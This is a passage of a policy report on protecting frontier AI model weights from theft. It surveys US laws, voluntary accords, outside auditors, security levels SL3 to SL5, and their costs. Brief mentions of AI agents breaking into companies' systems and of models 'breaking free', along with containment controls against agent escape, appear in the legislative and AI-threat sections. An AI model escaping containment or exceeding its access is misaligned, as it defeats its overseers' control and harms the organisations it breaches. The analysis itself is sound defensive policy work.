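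The department has to write the rules first. *CMMC for AI?*, by the law firm Crowell & Moring, points out that Section 1513 sets no deadline for them, although the department owed Congress a progress report by 16 June 2026. The department appears not to have issued any rules by early December. Congress also asked it to build as far as possible on CMMC, the contractor certification scheme, but the department suspended the scheme's next phase in July. *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform* (Harper, 2026) reports that officials were still reviewing industry's suggestions for reforming the scheme in September.

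Section 1513 has gaps too. It mentions insider threats only in relation to the department's own workforce, although its theft clause is broad enough to cover a lab's employees. It also applies only to AI systems the department acquires and their components, so a more capable model that a lab keeps for its own use could fall outside the rules. And the department must weigh better security against the downside of slowing AI development.

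A lab without Pentagon contracts is not covered. In May 2026 the Pentagon agreed to use AI from eight companies, including OpenAI and Google, on its classified networks. It left out Anthropic, with which it was in a dispute over military uses of Claude (Vincent 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*).

The government can set conditions faster when it wants to. In October 2026, the General Services Administration, which buys for civilian agencies, issued AI contract terms that officials could use immediately, without waiting for formal rulemaking (Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*).

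In the same defence act, Congress told the NSA to publish guidance on protecting AI from theft or sabotage by foreign states. The provision, in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6601* (2025), doesn't require labs to follow the guidance. The guidance could still be useful, because the NSA knows much more than any lab about how foreign intelligence services break in, and a later law or contract could make it compulsory.

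### Pledges and cooperation

The Trump administration has mostly preferred cooperation to regulation. The White House's June 2026 executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, invites labs to give the government up to 30 days' access to their most capable models before other selected partners get them. The order requires protection against insider risk for the government's access, but not for the labs' own staff. It also rules out using the scheme to create compulsory licences. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns of gaps in coverage if major developers decline to take part.

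That September, Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of oversight: controls on models' capabilities and behavior, an internal team that checks those controls, an independent outside auditor, and a committee of independent board members. This structure is sensible for supervising almost anything, but the controls the article lists concern dangerous capabilities and models that hack other systems. It doesn't mention the theft of weights or human insiders.

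The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and said companies should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." An outside auditor could still become important if the companies let it examine their security and publish its findings, but the accord leaves those choices to the companies.

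In November OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and seven other companies joined six countries in signing the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Google and Meta didn't sign. The Next Web reported that the call includes promises of outside testing "where appropriate" and of shared alerts about serious incidents, but no deadlines or common limits on risk. Neither promise specifies how a lab should guard its weights.

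Some government pressure on labs may be hidden. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reports that the White House was working with AI companies on safety measures it kept secret, and lawmakers criticised its approach as ad hoc. The Congressional Research Service notes that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced hacking abilities. Officials can be forceful with a lab even while they praise voluntary cooperation, but outsiders can't tell whether they have demanded better protection of model weights.

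### Assessors who work inside the labs

In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff access much like an employee's. It compared them to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, though it can require narrow redactions. In November OpenAI announced agreements with the AI research organisations METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and can publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

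It is unclear whether any of these assessors are allowed to test a lab's defences against theft. Their main expertise is in the capabilities, behaviour and inner workings of AI models. Testing defences takes different skills, such as smuggling data past an egress limit or searching old servers for stray copies of a model. Six people with wide access to a company may still notice careless habits that an occasional visitor would miss, but they also give a spy six more people to target.

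The comparison with bank examiners also overstates the assessors' power. A bank examiner works for a regulator that can order the bank to change and punish it for refusing. The assessors are there because the lab invited them, and they can embarrass the lab but can't force it to change.

A fuller proposal already exists. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, want outside auditors to examine a company's security as well as its models, and they explicitly include the theft of an AI model. They propose four levels of assurance:

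- At the first level, the best of current practice, auditors depend heavily on what the company tells them and mainly judge a particular system.
- At the second, they see more private information, rely less on the company's statements and look at risks across the whole company.
- At the third, they take still less on trust, but the methods aren't ready.
- At the fourth, which also isn't feasible yet, they could rule out any serious deception by the company.

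Brundage and colleagues recommend the second level as a near-term goal for the leading labs. METR's access to Anthropic seems deep enough for that level, but an assessment that omitted theft would be too narrow. A second-level security audit could probably determine whether the labs are near SL3, since auditors could count the people with access and test the controls themselves.

The proposal also addresses weaknesses of older audits. Companies that handle card payments often let their security lapse between yearly assessments, so Brundage and colleagues want an audit's conclusions to expire when the facts behind them change, with automatic monitoring in between. They also recommend standard terms of engagement and a body to supervise auditors, like the one that oversees US accounting firms, to stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor. Staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce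 contributed to the paper, so some contributors' employers would benefit from more demand for audits. Nothing yet requires a lab to buy an audit or act on its results.

### Investors, insurers and cloud companies

Anthropic's plan to sell shares gives investors some influence. Under US securities law, buyers of newly issued shares can sue if the offering document was materially false or left out something important, without proving that the company meant to mislead them. A public company must also generally disclose a cyberattack within four business days of deciding that it is material, and the theft of a leading model would almost certainly be material.

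These rules punish bad disclosure more than bad security. A company that warns investors about infiltrators, as Anthropic did in its filing, protects itself from a later complaint that it hid the danger, even if it doesn't improve its vetting. But the warning has to be honest. Alphabet, Google's parent company, agreed in 2024 to pay $350 million to settle a suit by investors who said it had hidden a flaw that exposed users' data on its social network, Google+.

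Liability might even make labs publish less about their security. In 2023 the Securities and Exchange Commission sued the software company SolarWinds after a Russian espionage operation exploited its products. A judge dismissed most of the case in 2024 but allowed claims about a detailed security statement on the company's website. The commission dropped those claims in 2025. A lawyer who followed the case might advise a lab to write "we restrict access" instead of saying how many people have access.

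Insurers seem to be moving away from covering AI risks. Some have asked regulators to let them exclude AI-related harm from their policies, which would leave them no reason to ask how well a lab prevents it. Brundage and colleagues urge governments to decide those requests quickly, and suggest that governments buy only from AI labs with explicit insurance for AI risks. An insurer that had to pay for the misuse of a stolen model would probably want to inspect the lab first, although nobody has the claims data to set a sensible price.

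Cloud companies have more power over the labs than ordinary customers, who care mainly about their own data. Amazon, Google and Microsoft could refuse to host a valuable model unless the lab adopts certain controls, much as card networks set rules for shops. But they compete for the labs' business, and some invest in the labs, so they are more likely to sell security features than to demand their use.

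### Four ways to govern security, and a fifth

In RAND's *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) examined what a stronger system might involve. They studied seven American security schemes, including those for nuclear, chemical and health care organisations, and interviewed experts. They found that the schemes need a capable organisation in charge, clear requirements, verification and enforcement, and that companies comply less when one of these is weak. They then described and rated four approaches for AI.

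| Approach | Who checks | Security | Likely compliance | Burden on labs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standards set by law | Government inspectors and auditors | High | High | High |
| Approval to sell to the government | Outside assessors | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Certification run by the industry | Outside assessors and an industry committee | Medium to low | Medium to low | Low |
| Self-regulation with government help | Nobody has to | Low | Low | Low |

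These ratings are the researchers' judgments, since nobody has tried the first three on AI labs.

Under the first approach, Congress would create an institute in the Commerce Department. Its staff could inspect labs in person, try to break in, and suspend operations that failed these checks. This is the only one of the four approaches that would cover every developer of high-risk models, and the one most likely to produce defences against foreign states. Mitch and colleagues warn that it could be expensive, slow innovation and hurt smaller firms. A new agency might also write rules that researchers can't work under, or struggle to hire people who understand the labs' systems.

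The small number of labs makes inspection more practical than it was for defence contractors. A few dozen good inspectors could cover every leading American AI lab.

Making these controls a condition of approval to sell to the government is less intrusive, because a lab can decline to take part. But this also limits the government's leverage. If officials asked for too much, labs with plenty of private customers might stop selling to the government, and the government might relax its demands if it badly wanted their models.

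Industry certification would draw on people who know how the labs work, and companies may take rules more seriously if they helped write them. But the industry would need a way to punish members that break the rules. Card networks can fine shops for violations because shops need to accept cards. AI labs have no equivalent enforcer unless cloud companies or chip makers take on that role.

The present American system is closest to the fourth approach. The Frontier Model Forum, whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, runs a channel through which its members share information about threats. The forum's director, Meserole (2026), argued to a House subcommittee in *The AI Security Landscape* that building on trusted relationships is faster than creating new institutions. He also said that many of the important controls for AI are basic to all cybersecurity, which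 weakens the case for waiting for new standards. The forum can spread good practice, but xAI isn't a member and no member has to answer to an inspector.

The government could also run the security itself, an option that isn't among RAND's four. It could guard the most capable models in its own buildings, or copy the arrangement at its nuclear weapons laboratories, which the government owns and contractors operate. A 2025 House bill proposed an NSA security plan that, according to congress.wiki's (2025) summary, would have included a "what-if" scenario for highly secure, government-run AI systems. The guidance that Congress later required doesn't have to include such a scenario.

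The case for government help is that an agency can do things a company can't. It can search government records when it vets staff, use secret intelligence about who is trying to break in, and consider the harm that a theft would do to the whole country. RAND and the SL5 standard both expressed doubt that a lab could resist the most capable states without such help.

The strongest reason for caution about government control is that the CIA and the NSA both failed to control their own insiders. Secrecy would make such failures even harder for outsiders to find. Government control would also put the most powerful AI systems under whoever ran the executive branch, and many researchers might leave.

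The government could instead offer vetting, threat briefings and test attacks while labs kept control of their models. Mitch and colleagues include such help in the fourth approach, and a presidential memorandum of June 2026 tells defence and intelligence agencies to work with industry on securing data centres and advanced AI. The government could combine these services with compulsory standards. On their own, the services would mostly help labs that already wanted to improve.

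### What the next Congress may consider

The bill most relevant to model weights comes from Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat. According to Vincent, it would apply to companies with Pentagon AI deals worth $100 million or more. They would have to tell the Pentagon who has access to their model weights, certify at least every 90 days that the information is still accurate, and report a theft within 72 hours of discovering it.

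The regular reports may matter more than the 72-hour deadline, which applies only after someone notices a theft. Repeated counts would show officials whether the number of people with access was rising, as it did at the NSA. A false certificate could also be expensive, since the government can sue contractors that lie to it. Overstating its security score cost MORSECORP money. But the bill makes the guidance on reducing insider risk voluntary, so a lab could truthfully report that far too many people had access and still comply.

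Parts of this could become law through the yearly defence bill. Fox's *Sen. Jim Banks warns of Chinese insider threats in US AI labs* presents the reporting rule as part of that bill, and says Banks is particularly concerned about Chinese nationals working in the labs. Limiting access would be better than targeting nationality, because it also protects against American employees and stolen logins. A House amendment proposed in June would have the Pentagon issue voluntary guidance on insider threats (House Rules Committee, 2026). *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) reports that by mid-October the House had passed its version of the bill and the Senate's armed services committee had approved another.

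Any bill that hasn't passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to start again. Incident reporting is likely to return, because members of both parties have proposed it:

- A separate Gillibrand bill would require Pentagon contractors to say whether anyone had accessed or altered model weights in an incident, according to PolicyRisk.
- Senator Mark Warner's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* aims to improve how the government tracks AI security and safety incidents.
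- The Great American AI Act, a draft by one Republican and one Democrat in the House, would have developers report critical safety incidents to the Commerce Department. PYMNTS reports that Senator Jerry Moran thought such a rule might attract more bipartisan support as a separate bill.

OpenAI proposed in June that Congress write recent and pending state laws into a national framework (Khan 2026, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*). The effect on weight security would depend on what Congress added. If it copied SB 53 and barred states from going further, labs nationwide would have to publish a plan, but no state could require a specific control or an inspection.

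Lawmakers may also bring about these controls through rules on containing AI systems. After OpenAI's agents broke into another company, Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted to add such rules to the FRONTIER Act, another House proposal (Kelley (2026), in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*). Some controls, such as closed networks and limits on outgoing data, stop both an AI agent from escaping and a thief from stealing the model's weights.

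Democrats will control both houses from January, which should give such bills more hearings. The bills will still need President Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in each house to override his veto. The easiest route for a requirement to protect model weights is the yearly defence bill, because Congress has passed one every year for more than six decades and presidents rarely veto it. But its AI rules tend to cover only companies that sell to the Pentagon, so a lab could avoid them by not taking military contracts.

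## Are AI labs different enough to break the pattern?

Hospitals, defence contractors and intelligence agencies took years to apply protections they already understood, and many applied them only partly. Their record is a reasonable starting point for predicting what AI labs will do, but labs aren't much like any of these organisations. Labs are richer than hospitals, there are far fewer of them than there are defence contractors, and they are racing one another.

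### Few deciders and one large file

Unlike PGP's users, a lab's management doesn't have to wait for anyone else. It can cap outgoing data, shorten access lists and, like Google, require hardware keys for all its staff.

Model weights are also unusually easy to guard. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a think-tank study that drew on 21 experts, calls them "uniquely defensible". Nobody can memorise terabytes of numbers or pass them on in conversation, and moving them out unnoticed is hard. RAND adds that most uses of a model don't require unrestricted access to the full weights. A lab can give researchers a narrower tool that runs their experiments but prevents them from copying the weights, which disrupts their work less than taking away their access.

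New techniques may also help. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) proposes checking that a model's answers are genuine, so that a thief can't hide pieces of the weights in them. The aim is to make a covert theft take days or years instead of minutes or hours.

Labs can afford to hire the people this work requires. In his February 2024 talk *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, Jeffrey Ladish recalls that Anthropic's security team in 2022 consisted of him and one other person, both part-time. By the time of the talk, the team had grown to a few dozen people and planned to double. According to Thiergart and colleagues, OpenAI's security chief and Anthropic's deputy security chief both contributed to the draft SL5 standard, so the leading labs almost certainly know what the top security level requires.

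These are real advantages, but the CIA and the NSA also had authority over their own networks, expert staff and secrets they badly wanted to keep. Estimates of the labs' progress don't suggest that they are quickly breaking the pattern either. In his 2024 talk, Ladish guessed that most labs were between SL2 and SL3. Thiergart (2025), co-leader of the SL5 Task Force, estimated in the May talk *Security* that most leading labs were finishing SL2 and getting solidly to SL3, with a few perhaps starting on SL4. The reviews reported in December 2026 put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3.

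These are informal or second-hand judgments by different people, and a lab can close many gaps without reaching the next level. Still, the two leading labs don't appear to have moved past SL3 despite almost three years of rapid growth.

### AI helps guards and thieves

Much security work is tedious, which is one reason organisations let it lapse. An AI model can read every access log and review a request for new software within minutes. Researchers would then wait less and have less reason to work around the rules. A lab can also use its newest model to look for flaws in its own code before anyone outside can use it.

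Zach Stein-Perlman, the researcher who writes the blog AI Lab Watch, expects AI to dramatically speed up some kinds of security work before SL5 becomes necessary. He suggests that labs focus for now on work that AI won't speed up much, and on whatever must be in place before AI can do the rest.

Attackers will have similar tools soon afterwards. Thiergart said that a few days before her talk, somebody had used OpenAI's o3 model to find a previously unknown flaw in the Linux kernel, something people had considered a high bar for AI. The think tank IFP describes the 2026 releases of Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5 as a significant jump in models' ability to carry out large cyberattacks on their own. That August, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon's cloud division and more than 100 other organisations signed an open letter about the threat (Sabin, 2026, *Tech giants warn time is running out to prepare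 for AI threats*).

Sella Nevo, who led RAND's 2024 study of model weights, argues in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that attackers will benefit from new tools first. They can use a tool at once, while defenders often have to evaluate it, get approval and coordinate with others. This argument probably applies better to a hospital than to a lab, which can fix its own code the same day. But labs also rely on other companies' software, and Cathedral's AI agents got into Anthropic's business systems through such software.

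AI helps least with the slowest parts of SL5, such as constructing buildings and getting new security features into chips.

### The price of falling behind

The main argument for pessimism is that strict security slows a lab down while its rivals keep going. AI Lab Watch found that companies' published plans reached only SL3 or SL4, even for very powerful AI. Stein-Perlman thought this was very inadequate but not surprising, because a company that adopted SL5 when its rivals didn't would become less competitive. He noted one exception, Anthropic's stated aim of defending against attacks by states, but doubted it was credible. He also warned that companies were likely to abandon burdensome plans.

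Anthropic's 2026 revision, which dropped protection against states as a condition on its own work, supports his view so far. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic now argues that some of its old commitments make sense only if other companies match them, because otherwise it might fall behind, which it thinks would be bad for safety. Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic, writing for himself in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, expected the move away from "hard commitments" to upset some people, and pointed out that the company had always reserved the right to revise them if other developers didn't make similar ones.

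Google DeepMind, which presents its security levels as recommendations for the whole field, reasons similarly. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) shows that the company counts "substantial costs to innovation" as a reason against stronger security for models that could manipulate people on a large scale.

Delay is expensive. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) estimates that opening a typical 100-megawatt American data centre a year late would cost more than $500 million over its lifetime. At the same rate, a three-month delay to a site ten times as large would cost about $1.25 billion. Carnegie was studying delays such as slow permits and grid connections, but an equally long wait for shielded walls or specially designed chips would cost as much.

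To use invented numbers, suppose a lab is three months ahead of its competitors and strict security would slow its research by 10 percent. The lab would lose 1.2 months of its lead in a year. If a theft would wipe out the whole lead, security would have to lower the yearly chance of theft by 40 percentage points just to offset that loss. A foreign state might not share a stolen model with the lab's competitors, in which case security would do even less to protect the lead. If the controls slowed research by only 1 percent, a reduction of four points would be enough.

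The example leaves out harm to everyone else, which is the main argument for strict security. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models Is a National Security Priority* warns that stolen models could help Chinese hackers attack American infrastructure and speed up China's own AI research. Theft of labs' secrets could also hurt people who have never used their products. Faisal reports that in December 2026 the NSA warned that undisclosed discoveries by AI companies posed a "significant threat" to cryptographic systems. If spies stole those discoveries, much of the damage would fall on banks, their customers and governments.

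According to Faisal, Anne Neuberger, the former deputy national security adviser, also told the *Financial Times* that the labs' spending on cybersecurity doesn't match what they say about risk. The reports of her remarks give no budget figures, and the labs don't appear to publish comparable ones. At last known count, 5.2 percent of Anthropic's employees worked in security and related roles, which is substantial for an ordinary company. But Ladish guessed that SL5 would take about a third of an AI company's budget. One figure measures staff and the other is a guess about money, but a gap that wide supports Neuberger's point if the labs mean what they say about states stealing their models.

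### Copies in other people's buildings

A lab controls its own network, but it increasingly runs its models elsewhere. Companies are building data centres at a record pace, and IAPS expects many to be built outside the West because power is short and permits are slow at home. It argues that these sites will be especially vulnerable. It also says that adding security to a finished data centre is harder and more expensive than including it from the start, and that some protections can't be added later. Any ordinary site that opens now could therefore be difficult and expensive to upgrade if its owner later needs SL5.

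Ladish uses the F-35 fighter to show what happens when many companies share a secret. China stole many of the F-35's designs by breaking into less secure contractors and using that access to reach others. The US government had strong reasons to protect the designs, but their security depended on the least secure contractor.

Sites abroad can also suffer physical attacks. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) describes how Iranian drones damaged three of Amazon's data centres in the Middle East in March 2026. Nobody stole a model in those attacks, but a lab can't protect a building from an army, and the building's safety depends partly on the host country.

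This weakens the argument that a lab can decide for itself. A lab can choose its partners and put conditions in contracts, but chips and space are scarce, so it may not be able to refuse a partner that falls short.

### How long SL4 and SL5 would take, and what they would cost

A determined lab could probably reach SL4, but RAND says this requires significantly more compromises on productivity, convenience and efficiency than the lower levels, and perhaps changes to how data centres work. SL4 also requires four independent layers of security, compared with two at SL3 and eight at SL5. RAND didn't estimate the cost. Ladish thought self-interest might get companies to SL3, and some of them to SL4, but not to SL5.

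People who have studied SL5 disagree about the time it needs, partly because they are describing different things.

| Source | What the estimate covers | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ladish, 2024 | SL5 at an AI company | Up to five years of research and development | About a third of the budget |
| AI Lab Watch | Preparing to switch to SL5 | About two years at best; going faster is probably too expensive | "Very costly", mainly through slower development |
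| Nevo | A US government programme that makes SL5 possible | Two to three years | Tens of billions of dollars for full-scale sites |
| Thiergart and colleagues, 2026 | Giving labs the option of SL5 | By 2028 or 2029, then six months to switch it on | Not estimated |

Ladish took the five-year figure from RAND's interim report and said he didn't know whether it was right. Nevo's figure of tens of billions probably includes the chips and buildings of whole data centres, much of which a lab would buy anyway, so it probably overstates the extra cost of making them secure. IAPS reports that companies were planning to invest hundreds of billions of dollars a year, most of it in AI data centres. The industry could therefore afford a few highly secure sites, but it is less clear that one lab would pay for its own if its competitors didn't.

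SL5 looks more achievable than it did in 2024. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) concludes that companies could build SL5 sites today with proven technology, if the sites only run finished models. Its design relies on strict separation between parts of the system and on data diodes, which let information travel in only one direction. The software is fixed and few people may enter, so the sites wouldn't suit researchers who change their code every day. RAND recommends such sites for national security, emergency services and trials. The remaining step is to design one in detail and build a prototype.

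Training and research are harder to protect, and there is less time to protect them. Thiergart and colleagues note that OpenAI expects to have automated researchers by 2028. If that forecast and their own dates for SL5 are both right, even a lab that started work in early 2026 could have its most valuable models before the buildings meant to hold them are ready.

Nevo's partial answer to the problem of speed is for the government and companies to build the tools for SL5 now without requiring anyone to use them yet. Building them doesn't slow research, so a lab would give up little of its lead until it decided the danger justified doing so. Small pilot sites that only run models could come first, and could also hold a model in an emergency if it turned out to be more dangerous than expected.

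If a lab prepares a secure site but delays moving its work there, it avoids most of the early disruption to research. The move will still disrupt research later, probably when the research is going fastest and competitors are closest. Preparation also takes engineers and money that the lab could use for products that bring in revenue now.

### Would it be a mistake to lock everything down?

Some people who worry a lot about theft still think a lab shouldn't adopt the strictest controls by itself. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, another post from Stein-Perlman's blog, argues that even a company focused on safety shouldn't move to SL5 alone, partly because less careful companies would be rushing ahead. If SL5 is too burdensome, he wants such a company to be substantially more secure than its competitors and prepare to prove it. He also wants it to say publicly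 that the race keeps security poor, and to seek an agreement that lets all companies improve together.

Thiergart thinks the extreme compartmentalization of American intelligence agencies would make labs too unproductive. Engineers would also refuse to move to a desert to live beside a data centre. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say protecting research ideas at the top two levels could require limits on remote work, travel and communication. Scientists who can't discuss their work won't hear each other's ideas or catch each other's mistakes.

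These are good objections to SL5 for everyone and to strict secrecy about every research idea. They are weak objections to counting the copies of a model, requiring hardware keys or removing unused access. A lab can also apply the harshest rules only to its most dangerous models.

#### Suspicion of foreign-born staff

Labs rely heavily on technical staff who aren't US citizens, though Thiergart's figures on this are informal. She thinks nobody else could fill some of these jobs. Tighter vetting could delay or exclude these people, and colleagues might start treating them as suspects. The fear of spies has some basis. Constantin reports that a Russian faces charges of stalking staff at Palantir, a US data company that works for the military.

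But even an accurate screening method would mostly flag innocent people. Suppose a lab has 1,000 employees, one of them a spy, and its method has a 90 percent chance of catching the spy and a 5 percent chance of wrongly flagging each of the others. It would flag about 50 innocent people. If the lab first limited access to 50 people and screened only them this way, it would wrongly flag two or three.

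Nationality is also a poor guide to who will leak secrets. Manning, Snowden, Schulte and Teixeira were all Americans with security clearances. Thiergart wants labs to welcome anyone who is on the American side and can pass new checks designed for the industry, since government clearance is too slow. Vetting people by what they can access, as the draft SL5 standard does, is also fairer than sorting them by birthplace.

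#### Secrecy that hides misconduct

Compartmentalization keeps employees from seeing other teams' work, including things they might want to report. The draft SL5 standard would also restrict people in the most sensitive jobs after they leave. A lab could use such rules to hide an unsafe experiment or an embarrassing breach. Even without them, OpenAI kept quiet about its 2023 break-in until a newspaper found out.

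Independent auditors who can see confidential material are the best available answer, because the public can then learn whether a lab is safe without seeing details that would help someone steal from it. Brundage and colleagues estimate, very roughly, that their first level of audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, and the second $1 million or more. The top two levels could cost several million dollars a year. A company that spends hundreds of millions of dollars training a model can afford any of these. It is harder to ensure that auditors can publish what they find and that employees can take concerns to someone outside their own compartment.

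#### The case for open weights

Supporters of open models think the whole effort is misplaced. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, argued in an open letter in July 2024 that America's adversaries are good at espionage and could easily steal models from most technology companies. Keeping models closed would therefore shut out universities and small firms without stopping hostile states. Publishing models lets far more people study them, find their faults and build on them.

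The argument is strong for models that add little to what anyone can already download. But Zuckerberg's claim about theft describes how weak security was, and a lab can improve its security. A lab can also release a closed model later, but it can't undo publication. RAND's test is whether a model's risks justify controlling access to it, so a lab could publish some models and restrict others.

Thiergart answers a related objection, that security hardly matters if China catches up and publishes its own models. She thinks sabotage would then become the greater danger. Once AI does much of the research, a few weeks of damage could decide who leads, so two evenly matched countries would have more reason to attack each other's systems. Many of the controls against theft would also protect against sabotage.

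### What would settle the arguments

Several of these disagreements are about facts that labs or governments could check.

| Question | Observation that would help settle it |
|---|---|
| How much do strict controls slow research? | A lab introduces a control to teams in random order and compares how quickly they finish experiments |
| Can a lab protect weights that many employees use? | Outside testers with ordinary staff logins repeatedly try to remove a dummy file the size of a model |
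| Does AI help defenders more than attackers? | Testers attack the same lab every few months with the newest models and a fixed budget, and record how far they get |
| Will labs pay for the top levels without being forced? | By the end of 2027, a lab has signed contracts for shielded buildings and chips with the required features |
| Can a lab switch to SL5 in six months? | A lab moves one working research team into a pilot site and times it |
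| How much would a thief gain? | Evaluators measure the gap between the best closed and open models on dangerous tasks |

The first of these would be the most useful and among the cheapest. When RAND's experts argued about lost productivity, they had only their own experience to go on. If a tight cap on outgoing data slowed research by 1 percent, much of the competitive case against it would disappear. If it slowed research by 20 percent, a lab could reasonably say it needed its rivals or the government to move first.

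Even if we could measure exactly how much a control slows research and how many thefts it prevents, people could still disagree about how closely an employer should be allowed to watch its staff, or how much risk a company should be allowed to impose on people who have no say in its decisions.
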